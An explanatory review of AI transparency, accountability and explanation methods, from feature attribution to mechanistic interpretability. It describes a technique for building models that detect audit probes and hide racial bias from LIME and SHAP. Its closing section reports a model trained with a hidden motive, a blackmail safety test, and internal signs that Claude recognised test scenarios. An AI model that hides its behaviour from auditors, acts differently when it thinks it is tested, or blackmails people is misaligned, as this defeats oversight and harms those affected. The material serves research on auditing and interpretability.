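# Transparency of AI Systems: Explanation, Public Understanding and Accountability

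## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

An AI system is transparent to a given audience when that audience can get information about the system, its decisions, or the organisation that builds or uses it. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) traces the idea of transparency to the Enlightenment belief that citizens should be able to scrutinise those who rule them, and to a Swedish law of 1766 that gave the public access to state information. AI has added a technical meaning, which is whether anyone can follow what a piece of software computes. One review that Aula and Erkkilä cite found transparency to be the most common principle in ethical guidelines for AI, but there is a good deal of disagreement about what should become visible, and to whom.

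Transparency can mean several different things, as the example of a refused loan shows. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a record of a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, describes an applicant called Alice who gives a bank all the information it asks for. The bank uses an AI system to assess her application, and she receives a refusal with no reason given. If Alice asked the bank to be transparent, it could give her the model itself, including its code and parameters. It could tell her which facts in her application counted against her. It could publish the system's error record for each group of applicants, or its lending rules, including the score below which it refuses and whether a member of staff looks at the case first. It could also name the person responsible for the decision and explain how to appeal.

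People call all five of these transparency, and the bank could supply any one of them while withholding the other four. Some would be much more useful to Alice than others. She could not act on anything in the code. If the bank can compute a true reason for the refusal, she might use it to correct a mistake in her file or pay off a debt before she applies again. The error record has no bearing on whether her own refusal was right, though a regulator or a journalist would probably want it first.

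### About what, and to whom

These cases differ in what the information is about and who receives it. The information can be about the model, a single decision, the whole system in which the model sits, or the organisation behind it.

| Information about | In Alice's case | Who can do most with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Code, internal numbers, training data | The bank's engineers, an outside examiner |
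| The decision | The facts that counted against her | Alice, the staff who handle her appeal |
| The system | Error record, cut-off score, human review | The regulator, researchers, journalists |
| The organisation | Lending policy, responsible person, route of appeal | Alice, the regulator, the public |

The ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, similarly lists what an organisation can disclose at four levels: the social and environmental context, the system, the model and the dataset. It describes transparency as a property that a system has when stakeholders receive relevant information about it. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, treats the explanation of outputs as only one part of transparency, alongside the system's purpose, the origin of its data, its effects on society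 and who is responsible for it. The study emphasises the metric, the quantity that a system's builders tune it to maximise, because a metric can reveal a purpose that the advertising leaves out. Its example is a pricing tool that is advertised as a way of finding what the market will bear but is actually tuned to maximise the property owner's profit. An applicant in Alice's position might likewise want to know whether the bank tuned its model to predict repayment or profit.

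The audience matters just as much. Chen separates users, the companies that deploy a system, and regulators, and lists different information for each. This scheme leaves out Alice, because the loan officer uses the bank's system and she does not. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat the people subject to a decision as a separate group, and add the general public and the watchdog organisations that uncover information on its behalf.

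Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, go further by defining transparency relative to an audience. In their definition, a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the extent that this person can get answers to the questions they legitimately need answered. They formally describe a role by the questions people in it need answered, what those people know about how the process works, and which records of actual cases they can read. Questions about the design of the process must be answered from that knowledge, and questions about what happened in one case from those records. The system is fully transparent to the role only if every question can be answered from the corresponding source.

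The researchers applied this to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, which interviews candidates by computer and scores their answers. They compared the existing procedure with several ways of adding the tool, and used interviews and design sessions with those involved to judge which questions each role could answer. One of the recruiter's questions is whether a given candidate meets the criteria. The recruiter can answer it when staff score the applications themselves, but only partly when staff meet to discuss the tool's ranking. When the ranking alone decides who goes forward, the recruiter cannot answer it for candidates below the line, because no one has looked at them. The model is the same in all these arrangements, so inspecting it would not reveal the difference.

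Rejections are also hard to challenge because neither the candidate nor the official who hears the appeal has all the relevant information. A separate part of the software scores each answer on its own, but a candidate who remembers the interview naturally imagines an interviewer who listened to the whole conversation and formed an impression. The official knows that answers are scored separately and can see the scores, so could notice that good answers had received strangely low marks. But the official cannot see how the software arrived at a score, or whether the software produced it at all, since the tool sends some answers to human scorers.

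Decisions made by people can be opaque, and software can make them somewhat easier to check. Without AI, an appeals official could not establish whether the municipality's staff had followed the prescribed procedure, because they kept only informal notes of their meetings. Adding the tool would not change this if staff still scored the applications themselves. If the tool's ranking replaced their scoring, the official could partly establish whether the procedure had been followed, presumably because software leaves records. These are the researchers' judgements about a planned system, and nobody has yet checked them against real appeals.

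### Why publishing a model does not explain it

Handing over the model is the most literal kind of transparency, but one of the least informative, because of how such models are made. In older software, a programmer writes the rules. A lending program might contain a line that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half of their income, and a person who can read the code can find that line. A trained model has no such line. Its builders start with a general formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a collection of past cases with known outcomes, such as earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. A training program feeds in a case, compares the formula's prediction with the actual outcome, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the formula predicts well. The code describes this procedure and the arithmetic,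 but whatever the model has learned about borrowers is in the parameters, so two banks could run the same code on different past customers and reach opposite decisions about Alice.

Some AI systems have parameters that people can read. Spiegelhalter's (2018) talk *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* shows how GLADYS, a program that diagnosed stomach pain from a computer interview with the patient, worked. Each answer added points for or against a peptic ulcer. In his example, smoking added 4 points, a family history of ulcers added another 4, and having had symptoms for less than a year subtracted 8. The evidence for an ulcer totalled 28 points and the evidence against it 12. The starting score was −8 because about 30% of such patients had ulcers. The final score, 28 − 12 − 8 = 8, corresponded to a 68% probability of an ulcer. A doctor who doubts the result can identify which score seems wrong.

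A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, also multiplies and adds, but it does so in layers. If *x* is the list of facts about Alice, the first layer computes *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of parameters, *b* is a list of further parameters, and *f* is a simple function that makes the result more than a weighted sum. The next layer does the same to *h*, and so on until the last layer produces a single score. Every entry of *h* combines Alice's income with her debts, her age and everything else, and each later layer combines those results again. The effect of an extra thousand pounds of income therefore depends on all the other facts. The largest networks have billions of parameters. Someone who has all of a network's parameters can reproduce the score exactly and still be unable to say what about Alice produced it.

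Specialists use two words for what is missing, though not always consistently. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, and also how well specialists can understand it. Explainability is how well someone can state the reasons for a system's output in a way people can follow. GLADYS is both interpretable and explainable. For neural networks, researchers have devised ways to compute an explanation after the fact. A statement that a refusal came mainly from high debts, if true, may be useful even if the network's internal workings remain obscure.

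Complexity is only one reason outsiders cannot see how a system works. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Aula and Erkkilä summarise as the secrecy of organisations, the skills needed to understand computational models, and the nature of machine learning models and the settings they operate in. The distinction is useful mainly because a remedy for one source does nothing for the others.

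Secrecy is a choice. The bank could show its model but prefers not to, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. A legal duty to disclose removes this obstacle. Some reasons for secrecy are good. Chen mentions that attackers can use detailed disclosures to reconstruct a model or its training data. In such cases, a regulator or auditor can inspect the model in confidence.

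A lack of technical literacy is a limitation of the audience, so even if the bank published everything, most of its customers would not understand it. The remedies are plain language, education, and people who can interpret the technical material for others. Aula and Erkkilä point out that such people are often missing. Transparency schemes tend to assume an audience able to examine and challenge an algorithm, but most citizens lack both the knowledge and the resources to do so.

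Machine learning models are opaque even to the engineers who build them, so neither disclosure nor education is enough. One can study a model's internals, test its outputs for errors and bias from outside, which Aula and Erkkilä call an algorithmic audit, or choose a simpler model in the first place. Chen says it is well documented that simple models are often less accurate. Spiegelhalter is more doubtful that simplicity has to reduce accuracy. He compared methods for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, using records of 1,309 passengers. A tree of four yes-or-no questions got 80.6% of the test cases right, against 79.4% for a neural network. The gap is small, and he calculated that the tree had only a 63% chance of truly being the best method. The result also has little bearing on models that read scans or hold conversations, but a loan application looks much more like the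 Titanic data, since it too is a short list of facts about a person.

In the same exercise, Spiegelhalter built a second tree, which he allowed to overfit the training data. It was as accurate as the small one but contained eleven questions, six of them about the fare, with cut-offs at values such as 7.7, 7.8 and 12. The whole tree is open to inspection and any single prediction is easy to trace, but a reader cannot tell from it who survived or why.

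### Technical explainability and public legibility

There has been confusion about who explanations are for. Chen defines explainability by what laypeople can understand, but most work on explainability serves specialists. The 59 builders of AI systems whom Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed or interviewed were chiefly concerned with accuracy and debugging, and much less with helping the people whom a decision affects. It is clearer to use two terms. Technical explainability concerns whether a person with the right training and access can say why a system produced an output. Public legibility is the degree to which people without technical training can find, understand, check and use what an organisation discloses. Malgieri and Comandé have already used "legibility" in this sense, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, for what individuals lack when an algorithm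 they cannot read determines their mortgage or the price of their insurance.

The four verbs in that definition follow a test from science policy. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on research data, makes the central claim that disclosure alone has very little value, citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a member of its working group. It says data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Spiegelhalter credits these four requirements to O'Neill and applies them to algorithms, and they fit the loan fairly well.

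Information is accessible if Alice can easily find it, which rules out a document on the bank's website under a title she would never search for. To be intelligible, it must suit the reader. The Royal Society insists that this requires different versions for different audiences, because even a specialist in one field may not follow a specialist in another. Information is assessable if Alice can judge how far to believe it by checking whether its claims rest on evidence, who produced and paid for that evidence, and what interest they had in the answer. It is usable if she can act on it, for example by correcting her file, applying elsewhere or appealing.

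Assessability is the hardest requirement to meet. The Royal Society concedes that only an expert is likely to be able to judge the competence of a scientific source, and that everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review. The same must hold for a bank's claim that its model is 95% accurate. Alice cannot check the figure herself, but she can reasonably check whether somebody independent of the bank has done so. Legibility for the public therefore depends partly on work that only specialists can do.

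A system can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Spiegelhalter describes a system that was explainable but not legible, even though it used fixed rules and no machine learning. The British government used to award hospitals stars through a complicated hierarchy of scores and thresholds. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge narrowly missed its third star, and its chief executive attributed this to delayed discharges and cancelled operations. Spiegelhalter worked through the rules by hand and found that the hospital would have earned the star if four more of its 417 junior doctors had complied with limits on working hours. Compliance would then have reached 395 out of 417, or 94.7%, which rounds to 95%. That would have earned one more point, which would have raised the scores above it in the hierarchy enough for a third star. This explanation is complete and exact, but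 it took a professional statistician a lot of manual work to find, and the head of the hospital had given the public a different one.

Chen uses medicine to illustrate the opposite case. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone fully understood how it works, and patients managed well enough with guidance on dosage and precautions. A lender could treat a neural network the same way, stating on one page, in ordinary words, what the system is for, what information it uses, how often an independent examiner found it to be wrong, who reviews a refusal and how to ask for a review. This would pass the four-part test even though nobody can say why the network gave Alice her score. She would know a lot about the system but not whether her own refusal was one of its mistakes. That matters less with aspirin, because a patient usually notices if a pill has failed, while a refused borrower never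 finds out whether she would have repaid.

An explanation can serve several audiences at once. Predict, a website that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery, offers explanations at five levels of detail: a verbal gist, charts and numbers that change as the user tries different treatments, text and tables on the method, the mathematics, and the code. Spiegelhalter reports about 30,000 users a month, both patients and professionals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends the same layering for any system with serious consequences, with short summaries for the public and links to deeper material for advocates and researchers. Its practical test is whether people without special training can find the rules, understand how the tool affects them, and predict its results closely enough to decide what to do.

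Legibility has a political justification as well as a practical one. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) holds that when public or private bodies use computers to govern people, those people must be able to establish that the power over them is legitimate. Those who hold this power therefore owe explanations suited to the capacities of reasonable citizens, and an explanation that only engineers can follow is not enough. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) make a similar point using two terms from the study of government. Transparency is nominal when information is available but its audience cannot understand or use it, and effective when the audience can. In their view, most explanation of AI remains nominal for the public because it is hard for lay users to follow, covers the model but not its surroundings,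 and gives people no way to change anything.

### What transparency contributes to accountability

People often ask for transparency because they want someone to answer for a decision, and transparency is easily confused with accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the government of the European Union, Bovens complained that accountability had come to resemble a dustbin filled with good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition that can be checked. By his definition, an actor is accountable to another body, which he calls a forum, if it must account to that body for what it has done, the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result.

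In the loan case the actor is the bank, not the model, because the model has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. The forum might be a financial regulator, a court or an ombudsman. The bank must first inform the forum of what it did and why. The forum must then be able to question the bank, and to challenge whether the information is adequate, before it reaches a judgement. Finally, the judgement must be able to lead to consequences, such as a fine, an order to reconsider or public embarrassment. Bovens insists on possible consequences because they distinguish being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not impose them itself. In many countries an ombudsman can only criticise, and leaves it to others to act on the criticism.

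Transparency supplies information but none of the other parts of accountability. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite of accountability, but not a form of it, because openness does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any specific forum. A bank that posts its error rates on a website has informed the public, but it has not answered to anyone for them. A regulator that examines the bank's model in private and can fine the bank for what it finds does hold the bank to account, though the public learns very little.

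The information must also be the kind the actor needs to justify its decisions, and a system's design can leave the actor without it. Brännström and colleagues listed questions for a hiring manager, including whether the manager could take responsibility for a decision, given how it was reached. The manager could answer this question under the old procedure, but not in the version where the software's ranking alone removed candidates before the interview stage. A manager called to account for those rejections would have had no way to justify them.

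## How do researchers explain what a model does?

A bank that has to justify a refusal needs a true account of why its model produced the score. It can use a model simple enough to read, as GLADYS was, or keep an unreadable one and compute an explanation afterwards. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. Many explanations sound reasonable but are not faithful, and in much of the research on explanation, researchers try to tell which ones are.

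### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin argues against explaining a model after the fact, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She argues that any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader cannot know which ones.

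An explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still be unfaithful, because it may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's model therefore could not show whether COMPAS used race in some way, and the company kept the actual formula secret.

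Rudin's alternative is to search directly for a short model that predicts well. A program called CORELS does this by looking for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of past cases the rules get wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules)

where *λ* is the price of a rule. If *λ* is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. With records from Broward County in Florida, CORELS arrived at three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and on the same records the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. A long list of factors also invites clerical error. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will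 contain at least one mistake.

Like Spiegelhalter, Rudin doubts that readable models have to be less accurate, and she calls the idea a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from being able to read its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

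Later work mostly supports her on tables, though "myth" seems a little strong. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results, remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly when the dataset is small. The strongest model is usually a set of boosted decision trees, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree is easy to read, but hundreds of them together are not. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable, did better than older readable models on nearly all the datasets its makers tried. It equalled boosted trees on two datasets and fell slightly short on three others. Readable models can also take more work to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed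 to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

A lender could therefore probably use a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy. Images and conversation are still exceptions. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can answer questions in English.

A model of a readable type can also be unreadable in practice, like Spiegelhalter's overfitted tree. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, examines additive models that include pairs of inputs. Researchers regard these models as glass boxes because they can draw the effect of each pair as a contour map, but the maps are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike forced every map to be a single smooth hill. On six benchmarks, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard additive model and approached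 the accuracy of the versions with jagged maps.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

When nobody can read a model's workings, the most common tool is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. The best-known program, SHAP, uses a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing winnings among cooperating players. In effect, the rule reveals the facts about Alice to the model one at a time and credits each fact with the change in the prediction when it is revealed. The size of that change depends on which facts came earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order.

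Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, write the share of input *i* as

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second is the amount by which *i* changes the prediction when it is added to *S*.

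Suppose that the bank's model uses only Alice's income and her debt, and that it behaves as follows.

| Known about Alice | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.20 |

With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half. If income comes first, it moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.60, a change of +0.10. If it comes after debt, it moves the probability from 0.30 to 0.20, a change of −0.10. So:

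*φ*(income) = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × (−0.10) = 0

*φ*(debt) = ½ × (−0.20) + ½ × (−0.40) = −0.30

The shares add up to −0.30, which is the whole distance from 0.50 to 0.20, as the rule guarantees.

Alice's income moved the prediction by ten percentage points in both orders, though she would naturally conclude from its share of zero that it played no part. Income counts in her favour on its own but against her once the model also uses her debt, perhaps because past customers who earned well and still owed a lot were bad at repaying. A share of zero does not show that the model left an input unused, because the input's effects may have cancelled out.

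The reverse inference, that a model uses any input with a nonzero share, is safer. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), one of the properties that single out Shapley's rule is that an input that never changes the output receives zero. This holds only if the program fills in missing facts without regard to the known ones. If it instead uses values that usually accompany the known facts, an input the model never uses can receive a share because it is correlated with one it does use.

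Létoffé and colleagues give a worse case than Alice's. Their model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first settles the output by itself, yet its share is zero and the second's is 0.25. This happens because *v* averages over other cases, including those where the first input is 0 and the second matters. The researchers propose "corrected" scores, in which *v* depends on whether a group of inputs is enough to guarantee the output.

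A defender of SHAP could reply that it answers a different question, namely why this case departs from the average. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows that there are many such questions, because an input can be unimportant in different ways. The model might never respond to it, it might add no information once the other inputs are known, or changing it in the real world might not change the outcome. An input can be unimportant in one of these ways but not in another. For example, a postcode may help to predict repayment although moving house would not make anyone a better borrower. The paper concludes that nobody should substitute one method for another, or rank them, without first checking that they address the same question.

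The model cannot run on "income only" with the debt left blank, so SHAP fills in debts from other applicants and averages the results. Some versions use a single reference value instead, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution. The number of groups also doubles with every input, so twenty inputs give more than a million groups, and in practice the program tries only a sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies this sampling, the choice of comparison cases and the randomness of training as reasons why one person can receive several different explanations.

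LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many randomly altered copies of Alice's application and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. Like a straight line drawn against a curve, the sum fits the model well near Alice's application and badly further away. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a different explanation.

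*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested both methods by replacing exact ages with age bands while keeping the model the same. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the set-up, had a large change in their SHAP attributions even though their predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from one run to the next, so its noise often hid any effect of the bands. An engineer at the bank could therefore change the reasons Alice receives just by choosing how to record her age.

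### Can an attribution mislead?

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest bank could hide a biased model from both programs. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, many of which combine facts in ways that no real person's record does. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such cases and built it into a model. The model decided by race when it received a real person's record, but used a harmless input when the detector recognised an artificial case. Because LIME and SHAP were mostly measuring the harmless behaviour, they largely attributed the decisions to the harmless input, and the biased model appeared fair.

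Others have since looked for defences. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, tries to make the two methods harder to fool. The attack works only if the model's maker sets out to deceive. An examiner with the code could find the detector, but one who receives only the explanations, or who runs LIME on the model without seeing its code, might well miss it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a result that applies to honest makers too. It covers methods, such as SHAP, that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the full difference from the average, and linear means that a feature's share in the sum of two models is the sum of its shares in each. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any share for Alice's debt and any response to small changes in that debt, the class contains a model with exactly that share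 and that response. A share of −0.30 is therefore compatible with a model in which paying off some debt would help Alice and with one in which it would hurt her, and someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which is the case.

This is because the shares compare Alice with other applicants, who may be very different from her, while she wants to know about small changes to her own application. The theorem assumes models that can bend sharply, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution to single inputs can fail even for extremely simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated. It recommends giving a share to a group of related inputs instead of dividing the credit within the group.

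Practitioners are more likely to notice that the methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks. When two methods ranked the inputs of the same prediction, the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this disagreement is expected because a method that measures the effect of a tiny change and one that measures distance from an average compute different quantities. The paper therefore advises checking that both methods explain the same output, divide up the inputs the same way and fill in missing facts the same way before drawing conclusions from a disagreement. This is sensible advice for a specialist, but Alice would receive only one explanation and never learn that the others existed.

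Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout to compare models that made the same predictions, and found that their attributions could still differ. SHAP may not be at fault, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways. But a bank that picks one of these models for its accuracy is also picking the reasons it will give customers, probably without realising it.

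### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up credit altogether. It states what would have had to be different for the output to change. To find one, a program searches for the application *x′* that is closest to Alice's application *x* and that the model would approve:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ 0.50

Here *f* is the model's approval probability, 0.50 is the bank's cut-off, and *d* measures how far apart two applications are. Suppose Alice owes £12,000. The program keeps her income fixed and lowers the debt until the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50, which happens at £7,000. The bank can then tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £5,000 less.

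This has two advantages over an attribution share of −0.30. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered application, and it gives Alice a figure she can act on.

The weak point is the word "closest", because somebody has to decide whether owing £5,000 less is a smaller change than earning £8,000 more, and the advice may depend on that decision. Rudin, who discusses a similar example with $1,000 of debt, objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database. One applicant could sell a car, while another supports a parent and has nothing to sell. The statement also describes the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If Alice spends a year paying off the debt, the bank may have trained a new model by then, or she may have used up savings that also counted in her favour.

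Létoffé and colleagues describe a companion to the counterfactual, which is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. For Alice, that set might contain only her £12,000 debt, if the model refuses everyone who owes £12,000, whatever their income. Every smallest set that guarantees the refusal must include at least one fact from each set whose change could reverse it. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision without changing any of the facts that supposedly guarantee it. Unlike SHAP, this kind of explanation comes with a proof, but the proof has to cover every possible application, which is manageable for a small tree and very hard for a large network.

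### Looking inside a language model

Unlike a loan application, the input to a language model may run to thousands of words, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers could compute how much each input word contributed to the answer, but that would not reveal what the model did with those words. Rudin makes the same point about heat maps that mark the parts of a picture an image network relied on. In her example, a photograph's heat map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked almost the same as its heat map of the evidence for a flute.

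In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out the computation a model performs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to studies of single neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. In 2014, for example, researchers found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. This approach was difficult to apply to language models because most of their neurons respond to many unrelated things. The likely reason is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts, which researchers call superposition.

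To untangle the concepts, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They then train a second network to reproduce those numbers from a much larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most of the units switched off at any moment. The training minimises

(error in reproducing the activations) + *λ* × (how much the units are active)

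The resulting units, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a point of grammar. By mid-2024 researchers could extract them from models with billions of parameters. Training does not assign meanings to features, as *Circuit-Diff* (2026) points out. A person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is active and proposes a label, which is a guess that needs testing. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling.

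The next step is to find out how features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced part of each layer of a model with features to make a stand-in whose steps they could follow. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and drew the result as a graph. A circuit is the set of connected features that carry out a task. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to a feature that makes "DAG" more likely.

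The stand-in reproduced much of the model's behaviour, but far from all of it. For a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with great confidence. For a single prompt, they could add a correction that made the outputs match exactly, but the correction itself was unexplained. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning cut the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and lost about 20% of the behaviour explained, but the pruned graph could still contain hundreds of nodes.

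The graphs also left out why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. A mechanism called attention determines this. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes this research, lists a July 2025 follow-up that adds attention to the graphs. Other researchers are changing the models themselves. Barez and colleagues describe methods that set most of a network's parameters to zero during training so that its circuits are easier to read. These methods apply Rudin's proposal to language models.

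A stand-in model may produce the right output in a different way from the original, which is Rudin's objection to explanations. Researchers therefore test a circuit by intervening in the original model. If the graph shows one feature driving another, suppressing the first should weaken the second and change the output accordingly. Experiments by Ameisen and colleagues generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

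### An experiment with spiders and ants

A study from July 2026 relies on intervention much more heavily. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it ever does. For each layer they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at that word and at later ones, and averaged the answer over a thousand texts:

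*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

where *h* stands for the activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, and then applying the model's own last step, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to bring about later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and the part of the activations that it picks out the J-space.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. In its middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6.

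They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" component already contained some of the answer "8", in which case the first exchange would only have swapped one answer for another. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, as expected if the model first arrives at the spider and then uses it to find the number of legs.

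The method did less well in a broader test. The researchers swapped a concept such as France for another such as China, then asked the model about the capital, language, continent and so on. Across all categories, the answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The method worked best for countries and badly for number words. It is unclear whether the model handles small numbers somewhere else or the lens fails to pick them up.

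The J-space also accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer, and much of what a model does seems to take place outside it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had been visible through the lens in all three tasks, but replacing it changed the output only in the first two. A concept can therefore be present in a model without contributing to the task, just as a model can use an input whose share is zero.

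Removing the strongest parts of the J-space gave a similar result. When the researchers did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging a text's sentiment barely changed. The lens therefore seems to capture an important part of multi-step reasoning but relatively little of the routine processing that makes up most of what the model does.

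Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's model with public parameters, so the finding is not limited to Claude. He was less sure of the finer details. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour, but also to miss some important things and raise many false alarms.

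### Turning activations into sentences

An expert still has to interpret a list of words like "spider". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces ordinary prose. One copy of a language model learns to turn activations into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations resemble the originals. This differs from asking a model to explain its own answer, because the description comes from the activations and has to contain enough information to rebuild them.

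The researchers tested the method on a model they had trained to have a hidden motive, which showed up in dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the new tool, but without access to the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability methods.

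The method has also produced more worrying results. In a safety test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, some descriptions read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing of the kind. Signs that the model was treating the task as a test appeared in the descriptions for 26% of cases on a well-known set of programming problems, but for less than 1% of real conversations.

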